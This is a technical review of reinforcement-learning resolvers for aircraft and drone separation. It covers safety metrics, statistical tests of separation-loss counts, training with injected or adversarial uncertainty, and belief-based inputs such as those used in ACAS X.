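The four cells can hold any measure of safety, but a resolver may improve on one measure and get worse on another.

*Losses of separation per episode* is the most direct measure, but it depends on how long an episode lasts and how many aircraft it contains. Each episode in Badea and colleagues' study has 10 aircraft and lasts about 21 minutes, which is at most 3.4 flight hours. Their 0.52 losses per episode are therefore at least 150 per 1,000 flight hours. Lewis and colleagues measured between 4 and 40 per 1,000 flight hours for their self-separating airliners.

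The comparison is only fair if the traffic is equally dense, which is hard to check. Badea and colleagues give the size of their airspace as 125 to 250 square nautical miles, but an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 155 NM in an episode, so the figures are probably the side lengths of the area.

*The share of conflicts solved* also depends on how many conflicts the resolver encounters or creates. A resolver that turns early might face 60 conflicts and lose separation in 6, a success rate of 90 per cent. Another that turns late and creates new conflicts with its manoeuvres might face 200 and lose separation in 10. Its success rate is higher, at 95 per cent, but it has more losses. Similarly, the 2022 resolver of Ribeiro and colleagues had more losses than MVP despite its 99.7 per cent success rate.

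Uncertainty can distort this share further because false conflicts count as solved. If noise produces many false conflicts, the success rate may rise while the number of losses of separation stays the same.

Studies also define success differently, and the definition of Pham and colleagues excludes safe manoeuvres with long detours.

*Severity* is usually the fraction of the required separation that the aircraft lost, (R − d)/R, where R is the required separation and d is the closest distance between them. If two airliners must stay 5 NM apart, the severity is 10 per cent when they pass at 4.5 NM and 80 per cent when they pass at 1 NM. A resolver could halve the number of separation losses by preventing only those at 4.9 NM, which would hardly change the risk of collision.

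The losses of separation that Badea and colleagues recorded in exact traffic were mostly shallow, with a severity below 20 per cent, but the paper gives no severity for the networks trained with uncertainty. The GPS study reports collision rates, which count only the most severe failures, so many losses of separation could have occurred even though its rates are near zero.

*Extra distance flown* measures how much farther aircraft fly to avoid each other. In the exact traffic of Badea and colleagues, avoiding other aircraft added about 10 steps, or 50 seconds, to an episode. They warn that a network trained to guard against uncertain positions may keep aircraft farther apart, which makes flights longer and uses more fuel. Such a network might have fewer losses of separation only because its aircraft take wider detours.

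A comparison should include delay as well as distance. The resolvers of Vlaskin and colleagues mostly keep aircraft on course and change their speed, so the aircraft may fly no extra distance and still arrive late. Shorter flights also don't necessarily mean better control, as the results of Badea and colleagues with delayed commands show.

### How much of a difference may be chance

Losses of separation are rare, so their number varies between sets of episodes even if the resolver stays the same. If losses occur independently and at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the difference between two counts is then the square root of their sum.

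Over 100 episodes, the rates of 0.52 and 0.48 correspond to 52 and 48 losses. The standard error of the difference is √(52 + 48) = 10 losses, or 0.10 per episode, so the observed difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The next table compares each condition that Badea and colleagues tested with the 52 losses in exact traffic.

| Condition | Losses in 100 episodes | Difference from 52 | Difference in standard errors |
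|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and position error, 50% probability | 48 | −4 | 0.4 |
| Wind and position error, 100% probability | 79 | +27 | 2.4 |
| Action delay, 50% probability | 78 | +26 | 2.3 |
| Action delay, 100% probability | 83 | +31 | 2.7 |

A difference of 2.4 standard errors would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so the increase from 0.52 to 0.79 is probably real under these assumptions. However, the table contains four comparisons, and each adds to the risk of a false finding. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, each difference would have to exceed about 2.5 standard errors. Only the difference for the condition in which every action was delayed exceeds that threshold.

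The number of episodes needed to detect a difference between two rates λ₁ and λ₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

for each condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For 0.52 and 0.48, the result is about 4,900 episodes per condition. For 0.52 and 0.79, about 140 are enough.

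At 248 steps each, 4,900 episodes take about 1.2 million simulation steps. Moec and colleagues used 3 million steps for training, so a test of this size is feasible, particularly as the network does not have to learn during it.

These calculations assume that losses are independent, but in dense traffic one badly timed turn may cause several. The description by Badea and colleagues also does not specify whether a loss that lasts several steps counts once or at every step. Two aircraft that cross at right angles at 450 knots and pass 4.5 NM apart spend about 25 seconds within 5 NM of each other, which is five steps. If each step counted, the 52 losses might come from only about 10 encounters. The standard errors would then be about 2.2 times as large, and the increase from 0.52 to 0.79 would be 1.1 standard errors instead of 2.4.

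A larger problem is that the table appears to rest on one training run per condition. Two networks trained in the same way can perform differently because training starts from random weights and involves random exploration. Suppose the true loss rate varies between such networks with a standard deviation of 0.15 per episode. The difference between two networks would then have a standard deviation of 0.21, or 0.24 with test error included, so a difference of 0.27 would not be unusual.

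Testing for 4,900 episodes can show that one network is safer than another, but researchers have to train several networks with each training method, and treat each network as a single observation, to show that one method is better. They can also reduce noise by giving all networks the same starting positions, wind and speed errors, and comparing their results episode by episode.

If a test ends without any losses, the Poisson formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. A simple upper bound is available instead. If the true probability of a loss in one trial is p, the probability of no loss in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the loss rate is therefore below

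3/N

A hundred episodes without a loss of separation are consistent with a loss rate of up to 3 per cent. Lewis and colleagues had no losses in 562 flight hours when aircraft broadcast four turning points at 3-second intervals, which is consistent with a rate of up to 5.3 per 1,000 flight hours. Their average for all runs with 3-second intervals was about 4 per 1,000 flight hours, which is within that limit, so the zero is not evidence that four turning points are safer than two. To demonstrate a rate below one loss per million flight hours, a resolver would need 3 million flight hours without a loss.

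The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. A test of ten thousand encounters in calm air with no loss of separation does not bound the loss rate in wind.

### From a simple simulator to a real aircraft

A resolver that passes all these tests has passed them only in a simulator. Moving it to a more detailed simulator or to an aircraft changes how the ownship responds to commands, which can cause further losses of separation.

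The mixed-fidelity study by Moec and colleagues offers some evidence about the first step. Two of the five algorithms gained 24 and 37 per cent in reward from starting in the simple simulator, and they also trained 20 and 16 per cent faster. Moec and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which these algorithms keep learning, may have eased the change of simulator.

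A higher reward does not necessarily mean better separation, though. In the reward function of Badea and colleagues, an aircraft earns 0.1 points for each step on a direct course and loses 10 points for a loss of separation. Ten aircraft can earn up to 248 points in an average episode. If each loss of separation counts once, preventing all 0.52 losses per episode would add only about 5 points, or 2 per cent of that maximum. Straighter routes alone could raise the reward by much more. They might also account for the 24 and 37 per cent gains, depending on how the reward weighs safety against efficiency.

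Measuring how much performance is lost when the simulator changes requires a network trained only in the simple simulator and tested in the detailed one, the equivalent of B. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026), a study of cooperating drones, includes such a network in its design. It also compares training from scratch in the detailed simulator with training in the simple one followed by brief fine-tuning in the detailed one. Training from scratch did not achieve a higher training reward in any of the 24 combinations tested, even though it ran for 3 to 10 times as many epochs (rounds of training). The study repeated its fine-tuning with five random seeds, which gives some protection against a lucky run, but its result, like that of Moec and colleagues, concerns reward.

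Few learned resolvers have flown on a full-size aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes one that flew on a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington State in 2021. The network trained for about a million episodes in a simple two-dimensional simulator, always against one intruder that never reacted or changed its intent. The network received the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft.

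The simulator was deliberately more restrictive than the aircraft so that the aircraft could fly any manoeuvre the network planned. For example, it limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the Caravan can manage 5.

When Osipychev and colleagues connected the network's output directly to the vehicle's controller, the mismatch in dynamics caused oscillations. They therefore used the network to fly the encounter in the simple simulator, then converted the path into waypoints with arrival times. The network generates 19 waypoints at 20-second intervals, and a final one from the original route brings the aircraft back on course. Calculating the whole plan takes less than 60 milliseconds. In simulated crossing, head-on and same-direction encounters, the vehicle's controller followed the waypoints and corrected errors in position and timing.

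This arrangement turns a step-by-step resolver into a one-shot resolver with a 400-second plan. The autopilot can correct the ownship's errors but not the intruder's. An intruder that flies 10 knots faster than predicted is 1.1 NM from its predicted position by the end of the plan. The design allows a separate monitor to track the accumulated error and either request a new plan or switch to a backup mode. A test of the complete system should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes, since a low rate of separation loss might be due to the backup mode.

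In over 10,000 simulated encounters, the resolver avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Allowing for sampling error, the failure rate is between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. In the failed cases, the ownship had started too close to the intruder, and Osipychev and colleagues consider most of those conflicts unavoidable. They still conclude that the failure rate is too high for the resolver to operate without a monitor.

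The high success rate belongs in A, because the intruder was predictable and the network had exact information. The 2023 paper gives no separation statistics from the flights, and a short flight campaign could not have measured the rate of loss of separation precisely. Thirty encounters without a loss would still be consistent with a rate of up to 10 per cent.

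## Training with simulated uncertainty

One way to prepare a resolver for wind, speed errors and unexpected turns is to simulate them during training. In *uncertainty injection*, the training program draws random disturbances for each episode, and the network learns from the resulting encounters. The learning algorithm can stay the same, because reinforcement learning already allows for random outcomes.

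### Average performance and worst-case performance

Let ξ stand for everything uncertain about an episode, including the wind, the errors in position and speed, and the behaviour of the other aircraft. Let G(π, ξ) be the expected sum of discounted rewards that a policy π earns under ξ. Uncertainty injection maximises the average over a distribution P, which the researchers choose:

maximise over π: E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

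*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as an average of this form.

Worst-case training replaces the distribution with a set U of possible disturbances, and maximises the reward under the most harmful one:

maximise over π: min G(π, ξ), over all ξ in U

The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a resolver can learn to fly either short or wide detours, with these losses of separation per 1,000 encounters:

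| Unforecast wind | Short detours | Wide detours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| 20 knots | 5 | 5 |
| 60 knots | 200 | 20 |

Wide detours cause slightly more losses in calm air because they bring the ownship closer to other traffic. If the program draws no wind in 90 per cent of episodes, 20 knots in 9 per cent and 60 knots in 1 per cent, short detours average 3.4 losses and wide ones 4.3, so training with injection favours short detours. If the program draws the 60-knot wind in 2 per cent of episodes and no wind in 89 per cent, short detours average 5.3 losses and wide ones 4.4, so it favours wide detours. Worst-case training produces wide detours however rare the 60-knot wind is.

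*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) sets up worst-case training as a game. Each agent has an adversary that can shift its observation by up to a fixed amount and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The agent learns the policy that does best against this adversary. In tests on standard multi-agent tasks, the method outperformed several others when observations were inaccurate.

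### One training episode with injected uncertainty

Two drones each fly at an airspeed of 20 metres per second. The ownship's ground track runs north and the intruder's runs west. The required separation is 50 metres. Without wind, they would pass 80 metres apart after 60 seconds, with the intruder crossing ahead of the ownship.

1. Before the first step, the program draws the starting positions and everything that will last for the whole episode. This includes the wind, each aircraft's speed error and the time of any unannounced turn. Here it draws a wind of 1.5 metres per second towards the east, no speed errors and no turn.
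2. At every step, it draws the short-lived errors. Each observed position gets a new error with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and some broadcasts may fail to arrive.
3. The network receives the noisy positions and the planned speeds, but not the wind or the true positions. It then chooses an action.
4. The simulator moves both drones in the actual wind and calculates the reward from their true positions. If it used the observed positions, noise alone could earn or lose points.
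5. At the end of the episode, the program draws a new wind and new speed errors. The algorithm updates the network at regular intervals, using the experience it has collected.

The wind slows the intruder to 18.5 metres per second over the ground. If neither drone manoeuvres, this light breeze reduces the miss distance from 80 to 16 metres.

After 10 seconds, the intruder is 15 metres behind where it would be at its planned speed. This is three times the standard deviation of the position noise, so a network with memory of earlier observations could detect the difference. A network without memory can only keep a wider margin in every episode or react when the drones get closer.

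A simulator can also vary intruder behaviour by episode or by step. Small random heading changes at every step mostly cancel out, whereas a complete plan drawn once per episode, such as a 30-degree turn after 40 seconds, requires the network to respond to a sustained change of course.

### Worst-case training for drones with false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) applies worst-case training to drones that follow fixed routes in BlueSky. At each decision, a drone can slow down or speed up by 5 knots, or keep its speed. With probability R, an adversary replaces the drone's next observation with a false one. The adversary can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by 2 metres per second and each heading by 5 degrees. It can shift the values for the drone and its neighbours at the same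 time.

A search for the worst false observation at every step would be slow. The method instead uses the value function V, a network's estimate of the future reward from a state S. If V is roughly linear near S, the lowest value within the limits κ is at

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

Here Ξ is the false observation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every entry shifts by its full limit in whichever direction lowers V. The error in the resulting lowest value is at most proportional to the squared size of κ.

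This shortcut changes the meaning of "worst case". Low-value observations show dangerous situations, so the adversary tends to cause false alarms, for example by making an intruder look closer than it is. It does not search for errors that hide a real conflict, although these may do more harm. The adversary used by He and colleagues would choose such an error if it led to the lowest actual reward.

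In the first phase of training, a network learns from accurate observations, and its weights then stay fixed. In the second phase, another network trains with false observations and two extra penalties. One penalty applies when the second network chooses differently for accurate and false observations of the same situation. The other applies when it departs from the first network's choices on accurate observations.

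Without the second penalty, the drones often came too close even when every observation was accurate, probably because a network can avoid the first penalty entirely by ignoring its observations.

The GPS study counts near mid-air collisions, which it defines as approaches within 100 metres. In many other drone studies, an approach at that distance would be close to the limit for a loss of separation. The results are approximate averages over 100 episodes:

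| Share of false observations | Trained on accurate observations | Trained with false observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 35% | increasing | near 0 |
| 95% | 18 | 5 |

With 95 per cent false observations, the robust training removed about 13 of the 18 additional near mid-air collisions, or 72 per cent. With 25 per cent, the ordinary network still performed well, so there was almost no lost performance to restore.

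### Vlaskin and colleagues: little benefit from position noise

Vlaskin and colleagues tested ordinary noise injection by adding Gaussian noise to the observed positions. Resolvers trained with and without the noise had similar numbers of losses of separation, and both had fewer than MVP.

The resolver trained without noise also outperformed MVP, so this advantage is not evidence for training with noise. Vlaskin and colleagues interpret the lower loss count as better robustness to noise, but that interpretation also requires a comparison with results without noise. For example, if noise raised MVP's losses from 10 to 14 and a learned resolver's from 4 to 8, the learned resolver would still have fewer losses even though noise added four to each.

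MVP may be sensitive to position noise because it divides the missing separation by the time to CPA. A position error of 10 metres therefore changes its velocity command by less than 0.2 metres per second when a minute is left, but by 2 metres per second when 5 seconds are left. A learned resolver does not have to follow this formula. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Fazlur Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024) had already examined how uncertain positions affect MVP and several versions of the Velocity Obstacle method, which looks for velocities that avoid a conflict. According to Vlaskin and colleagues, previous work had shown that position error harms conventional methods such as MVP.

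The small difference between the learned resolvers provides little evidence about the effect of persistent wind or speed errors. Gaussian position noise usually adds a new, independent error to each observation. Unlike the effect of an unmodelled wind, these errors do not build up as the aircraft approach each other.

Training with redrawn noise might teach a network the wrong response to a persistent error. A network with memory can reduce the noise by averaging several observations and ignoring small, sudden changes. But a real turn or speed change also looks small at first, and an average of ten positions recorded one second apart reflects the situation 4.5 seconds ago. The network may therefore recognise the change later than it would have without this training.

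### Fremond and colleagues: a threefold reduction in critical violations

Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, found a much larger benefit. They developed resolvers for a ground-based service that keeps drones and air taxis apart. The aircraft share one policy, which uses a transformer, a neural network that can weigh many inputs against one another.

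The injected perturbations included positioning noise, communication loss and sensor-related defects. The abstract does not list wind among them, so the reported benefit is not evidence that the training protects against it.

Models trained with perturbations were substantially safer than a baseline trained in ideal conditions. The most resilient model, trained with several perturbations, had a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline when tested with non-cooperative traffic.

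If both were tested in the same conditions, training removed two thirds of the violations that those conditions had added, or more if the baseline already had some violations in ideal conditions. However, this figure comes from the best of several versions, and the best result in a group is often partly due to luck.

The resolver remained robust in mixed cooperative and non-cooperative traffic with static intent (presumably meaning that intruders keep to one plan). It was modestly vulnerable when all traffic was non-cooperative with dynamic intent. The two conditions differ in both traffic mix and intent, so comparing them doesn't show which caused the vulnerability.

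A non-cooperative intruder or a late change of plan could contribute. The ownship must make the whole avoiding manoeuvre if the intruder does not cooperate, and it has less time to do so if the plan changes late.

Fremond and colleagues also simulated drones in the same airspace as airliners and light aircraft. They concluded that mixing this traffic remains hazardous when a ground-based resolver has a short look-ahead and too little time to react. In 30 seconds, a light aircraft at 120 knots covers about 1,850 metres, and a drone at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres. Training can help the resolver use that time better, but it cannot extend the look-ahead.

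### Why the two studies may have reached different results

The size of the disturbances could explain much of the difference. In the GPS study, robust training made almost no difference when a quarter of observations were false, but it made a large difference when nearly all were. The position noise in Vlaskin and colleagues' study may have been mild enough for the ordinary resolver to handle. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern outside aviation. Under mild uncertainty, improving performance in ideal conditions also improved robustness, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

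Communication loss can also do more harm than position noise, because the resolver receives no new information during the interruption. If an intruder flying at 20 metres per second turns by 30 degrees at the start of a 10-second interruption, it ends up about 100 metres from its predicted position. A resolver trained with uninterrupted communication has not encountered such gaps in training.

The two studies also used different measures. Critical safety violations may be a small part of all losses of separation. For example, if training reduced all losses from 100 to 97 and critical violations from 9 to 3, both studies' descriptions would fit the same experiment.

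Fremond and colleagues tested their best version with non-cooperative traffic. A baseline that has learned to rely on cooperation may perform particularly badly in such traffic. Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by training the same resolver with one disturbance at a time and testing every version in the same traffic.

### When the injected error has the wrong size or duration

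A simple model shows what happens when the injected error differs from the real one. A resolver plans to pass an intruder at a distance m and makes no later corrections. The actual miss distance is normally distributed around m with standard deviation σ. A loss of separation costs L points, and each metre of planned distance costs c points because it requires a longer detour. With R now standing for the required separation and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the expected cost is

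L × Φ((R − m)/σ) + c × m

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best planned distance:

m = R + σ√(2 ln(L / (cσ√(2π))))

For a required separation of 50 metres, a penalty of 10 points and a cost of 0.01 points per metre, this gives the following probabilities of a loss of separation:

| Error in training (σ) | Planned distance | Loss if real σ is 5 m | Loss if real σ is 15 m | Loss if real σ is 30 m |
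|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 m | 65 m | 0.15% | 16% | 31% |
| 15 m | 88 m | below 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 30 m | 118 m | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 1.1% |

If the real error is three times the 5-metre error used in training, the risk rises about a hundredfold. A step-by-step resolver could correct some of these errors, so its risk should rise less.

Researchers can expose this weakness by reporting results separately for each level of uncertainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*, for example, the guaranteed minimum success rate was lower under medium uncertainty than under low uncertainty, which a single average would have hidden.

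Simulated errors can match real ones in size but not in duration. In the GPS study, each observation is false or accurate independently of the previous one. When 35 per cent are false, the probability of ten false observations in a row is 0.35¹⁰, or about 1 in 36,000. A real drone could receive false positions for much longer if it were flying between tall buildings or if someone were deliberately falsifying its satellite signal.

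The test with 95 per cent false observations is a better approximation of a lasting failure, because the chance of ten false observations in a row is 60 per cent. Even the robustly trained drones had about five near mid-air collisions per episode in that test. A lasting failure could still differ, because a false position that drifts slowly may look more believable than one that jumps.

### Whether robustness carries over to other errors

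Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments to study how robust cooperating agents are to different disturbances. The agents controlled robot hands, swarms of small drones, road traffic and power grid voltage, and none of the tasks involved aircraft separation.

Of the 13 types of uncertainty, six affected the agents' observations, six affected their actions and one affected the environment. Li and colleagues disturbed the observations with random noise and two kinds of deliberately harmful error, applying each either weakly to all agents or more strongly to a single agent. The six action disturbances had the same structure, but replaced some of the agents' choices with random or deliberately harmful actions. For the environment, the researchers varied properties such as mass and velocity, and recorded the worst of 50 runs.

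Robustness did not generalise across types of uncertainty, or between disturbances that affect all agents and those that affect one. A policy that tolerated disturbances to every agent's actions could fail when a single agent had noisy observations. In air traffic, a comparable policy might cope with slightly inaccurate manoeuvres by all drones but fail when one drone has a faulty receiver.

This evidence bears only indirectly on training with simulated uncertainty. The basic experiments trained agents without disturbances and then measured their robustness. They show that robustness to one disturbance poorly predicts robustness to another, but they don't measure how much training with position noise, for example, would protect an aircraft conflict resolver against wind.

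Researchers could measure whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to others by training one resolver with wind, one with position noise and one with unannounced turns, then testing each against all three. Training a resolver with several disturbances together avoids relying on robustness to carry over. This may be why the most resilient version in the study by Fremond and colleagues was trained with several disturbances, although its training still covered only the types of error they had chosen.

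Training settings also affected robustness. Li and colleagues found that robustness could fall when all agents shared one set of network parameters, or when training used generalised advantage estimation, a common way of estimating how much better an action was than expected. The GPS study uses both techniques. Better settings alone improved robustness by an average of 35 per cent, so a comparison of training methods can mislead if researchers tune the settings for only one of them.

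### Overcautious agents

A resolver trained with large errors may keep a wide distance even when its information is accurate. He and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go around an obstacle. If the agent knows exactly where the obstacle is, the shortest safe path just touches the obstacle's edge. When the position is uncertain, the agent has to go around every place the obstacle might be. This wider path is safe but unnecessarily long if the observed position was correct.

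In the model above, a resolver trained with an error of 30 metres plans to pass at 118 metres. If the real error is only 5 metres, 65 metres would have been enough. In dense traffic, the extra 53 metres may bring the ownship into conflict with another aircraft.

Overcaution can also delay flights. The reward in the GPS study penalises proximity and speed changes but has no direct penalty for arriving late. A 10-kilometre route takes about 8 minutes at the normal cruise speed of 20 metres per second and about 22 minutes at the minimum of 7.5. The study found that both training methods were similarly safe with accurate observations, but it reports no flight times, so it doesn't show whether the robust drones flew more slowly.

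Training with a realistic mixture of small and large errors only partly solves the problem. Suppose the error in the model is 5 metres in half of the encounters and 30 metres in the other half, and the network cannot tell which applies. The best single planned distance is then about 108 metres, which is 43 metres more than necessary when the error is small. When the error is large, the probability of a loss of separation is 2.6 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for a resolver trained only with large errors.

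## Telling the agent how uncertain its information is

In the last example, the resolver plans to pass at 108 metres whether the error is small or large, and the average probability of a loss of separation is 1.3 per cent. If the resolver also receives the size of the error, it can plan to pass at 65 metres when the error is small and at 118 metres when it is large. The average planned distance then falls to 92 metres, which shortens flights, and the average probability of a loss falls to 0.65 per cent, even though the measurements are no more accurate.

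A *probabilistic state input* gives the agent an estimate of a position, velocity or intent, along with how uncertain that estimate is. A noisy input gives only the estimate, so "intruder 2,000 metres ahead" looks the same whether the sensor is accurate to 5 metres or to 50. Training with noise can teach a network how large the errors usually are, but not how large they are at a given moment.

### Four forms of description

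| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single uncertainty level | errors of about 5 per cent | the direction of the error and which aircraft it affects |
| Mean and covariance | an estimated position with an error ellipse | separate alternatives, such as a fork in the route |
| Possible trajectories with probabilities | 80 per cent straight on, 20 per cent turn | any path missing from the list |
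| History of observations | the last 20 positions | explicit probabilities, which the network has to infer |

A *covariance* matrix gives the size of the error in each direction and how errors in different directions are related. If Σ is the covariance of the relative position at the predicted CPA, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the relative velocity, the variance of the miss distance is approximately nᵀΣn. Suppose the intruder's position has a standard deviation of 1 NM along its track and 0.1 NM across it. If its track differs from the ownship's by 30 degrees and both fly at the same speed, the standard deviation of the miss distance is 0.97 NM. If the aircraft fly in opposite directions, it is 0.1 NM, but a single uncertainty level would be the same in both encounters.

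Rahman and colleagues found that the probability of detecting a conflict depends on the size of the errors and the geometry of the encounter. When the true time to loss of separation equals the look-ahead time, the probability of detection falls below 50 per cent. In such an encounter, a yes-or-no conflict flag sent to the resolver would switch on and off, whereas a conflict probability would change more smoothly.

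Covariance describes uncertainty poorly when an intruder may take one of several distinct paths. Suppose an intruder flying at 450 knots has an 80 per cent chance of continuing straight and a 20 per cent chance of turning 30 degrees. Two minutes later it will be either on its old track or 7.5 NM to the side. The mean is 1.5 NM to the side and the standard deviation is 3 NM, so a normal distribution with these values peaks at a point on neither path. A list of trajectories with probabilities keeps the two paths separate. The list could also come from an ensemble weather forecast, which runs the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, with one trajectory for each run. However, the list grows quickly with the number of intruders, since three intruders with two options each already give eight combinations.

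An agent that receives a history of observations does not need to be given the uncertainty separately. In the training episode described earlier, an unknown wind slowed the intruder by 1.5 metres per second, and each observed position had an error with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Predicting the intruder's position at CPA from its planned speed gives an error of 90 metres. A straight line fitted to the first 10 positions, taken one second apart, predicts the same position with a standard deviation of about 30 metres. After 20 positions, this falls to about 10 metres, with 40 seconds left to act.

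A recurrent network has a memory, so it could learn a similar calculation for wind or intent, though this isn't guaranteed. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) mentions an earlier resolver that used a long short-term memory network, the best-known recurrent type, to handle a varying number of aircraft. That task doesn't require remembering where the aircraft were before. Measuring the benefit of memory would require testing the same resolver with and without it in the same unforecast wind.

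### An intruder that may continue or turn

The *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the standard mathematical framework for decisions with incomplete information. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) uses a POMDP because imperfect sensors prevent the ownship from knowing exactly where intruders are. A POMDP adds two things to the decision process behind ordinary reinforcement learning: a set of possible observations and a function O, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

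Since the agent cannot observe the state directly, it can instead keep a *belief*, a probability for every possible state. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all previous states s. The transition function T first moves the old belief forward in time. The agent then multiplies the probability of each state by how well that state explains the observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

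Many learned resolvers don't tell the agent how uncertain its information is. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, for example, defines the state as exactly what the agent can observe, so the formulation has no hidden wind or intent to estimate.

Suppose an intruder is approaching a point where 20 per cent of traffic turns 30 degrees towards the ownship's track and the rest continues straight. If it turns, its heading changes by 1.1 degrees per second. Each heading measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The intruder's hidden intent does not change, so the update only has to compare how likely the latest measurement is under each hypothesis.

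| Time since the turning point | Heading change if turning | Measured heading change | How much better turning explains it | Probability of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0° | none | | 20% |
| 1 second | 1.1° | 0.8° | 1.3 times | 25% |
| 2 seconds | 2.2° | 1.5° | 2.4 times | 44% |
| 3 seconds | 3.3° | 2.4° | 11.9 times | 90% |

A resolver that ignored heading changes of less than three standard deviations would not have reacted to any of these three measurements. The belief combines them with the fact that one in five aircraft turns here.

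### How the best action depends on the probability

Let p be the probability of a turn, and suppose that a loss of separation costs 100 points. The ownship has three options:

| Action | Cost of the detour | Chance of a loss if the intruder continues | Chance of a loss if it turns | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0 | 0% | 90% | 90p |
| Turn 10° away | 2 | 0% | 30% | 2 + 30p |
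| Turn 30° away | 8 | 0% | 2% | 8 + 2p |

Holding course has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 3.3 per cent. The 10-degree turn is best between 3.3 and 21.4 per cent, and the 30-degree turn is best above that. At the initial 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 18 points for holding course, 8 for the 10-degree turn and 8.4 for the 30-degree turn. The first heading measurement raises p to 25 per cent, which makes the 30-degree turn the best choice.

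The 10-degree turn would never be the best choice if the ownship knew the intruder's intent. The ownship would hold course if the intruder were going to continue, and turn 30 degrees if the intruder were going to turn. A resolver that acts only on the most likely path would therefore hold course at the initial 20 per cent probability that the intruder turns, and its expected cost would be more than twice that of the 10-degree turn.

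The table treats the decision as final. A step-by-step resolver could also wait a second for another measurement, which leaves less time for the manoeuvre. An exact solution of the POMDP accounts for the value of that measurement, but the calculation has to cover every possible belief, which is rarely practical.

### How ACAS X uses a belief

Airliners and drones already have a collision avoidance system designed around such calculations. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, acts mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, a shorter horizon than most conflict resolvers use. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of uncertainty in the design of ACAS X. *Outcome uncertainty* is about what the aircraft will do next, and *state uncertainty* is about where they are and how they are moving now.

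The designers deal with outcome uncertainty before the system flies. They model the encounter as a decision process in which the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. They then use dynamic programming, working backwards from the possible collision, to build a table of the expected value of every advisory in every state. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the drone version of this table has seven state variables, 120 million grid points and five horizontal advisories.

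During the flight, the system handles state uncertainty. It updates its belief every second and represents it as a small set of possible states with weights. In the drone version, these come from an unscented Kalman filter, a tracking method that uses a few representative points to estimate a mean and covariance. The system looks up the value of each advisory in each of these states and calculates the weighted average:

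Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

It then selects the advisory with the best average, after adjusting for other requirements. This method, called QMDP, uses the same calculation that gave the expected costs in the intruder example. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) also describes calculating the table as though the state were known and accounting for measurement uncertainty only during flight.

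The division makes the calculation fast but introduces an error, because the table's value for holding course assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one second. In the intruder example, the system needed three measurements to reach 90 per cent, so the method would make waiting look somewhat safer than it is.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS, which uses a single estimate of each aircraft's position and straight-line prediction. The risk of a near mid-air collision, relative to flying without either system, was 0.090 with TCAS and 0.048 with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. The two systems differ in many ways, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the belief.

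On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model used to compute the table, which did not include such approaches. An aircraft on a parallel approach is likely to stay on its own track, but a model with random accelerations overestimates the chance that it will turn towards its neighbour. They suggest that the system may need additional information from the other aircraft.

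A learned resolver could use a belief in the same way if its network estimates a value for each action. The program would run the network once for each possible state and average each action's values, without retraining the network. Alternatively, the network could receive the belief as an input during training and learn to use it.

### Learned resolvers with an uncertainty level or intent as input

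Pham and colleagues gave their network the simplest probabilistic input, the uncertainty level σ, as the first of the 73 numbers in its state. Another 70 describe the predicted closest approach to each of up to 14 other aircraft, and the last two form a vector from the manoeuvre's return point to the location of the original conflict. In principle, the network could learn to choose a return point with more space around it when σ is high.

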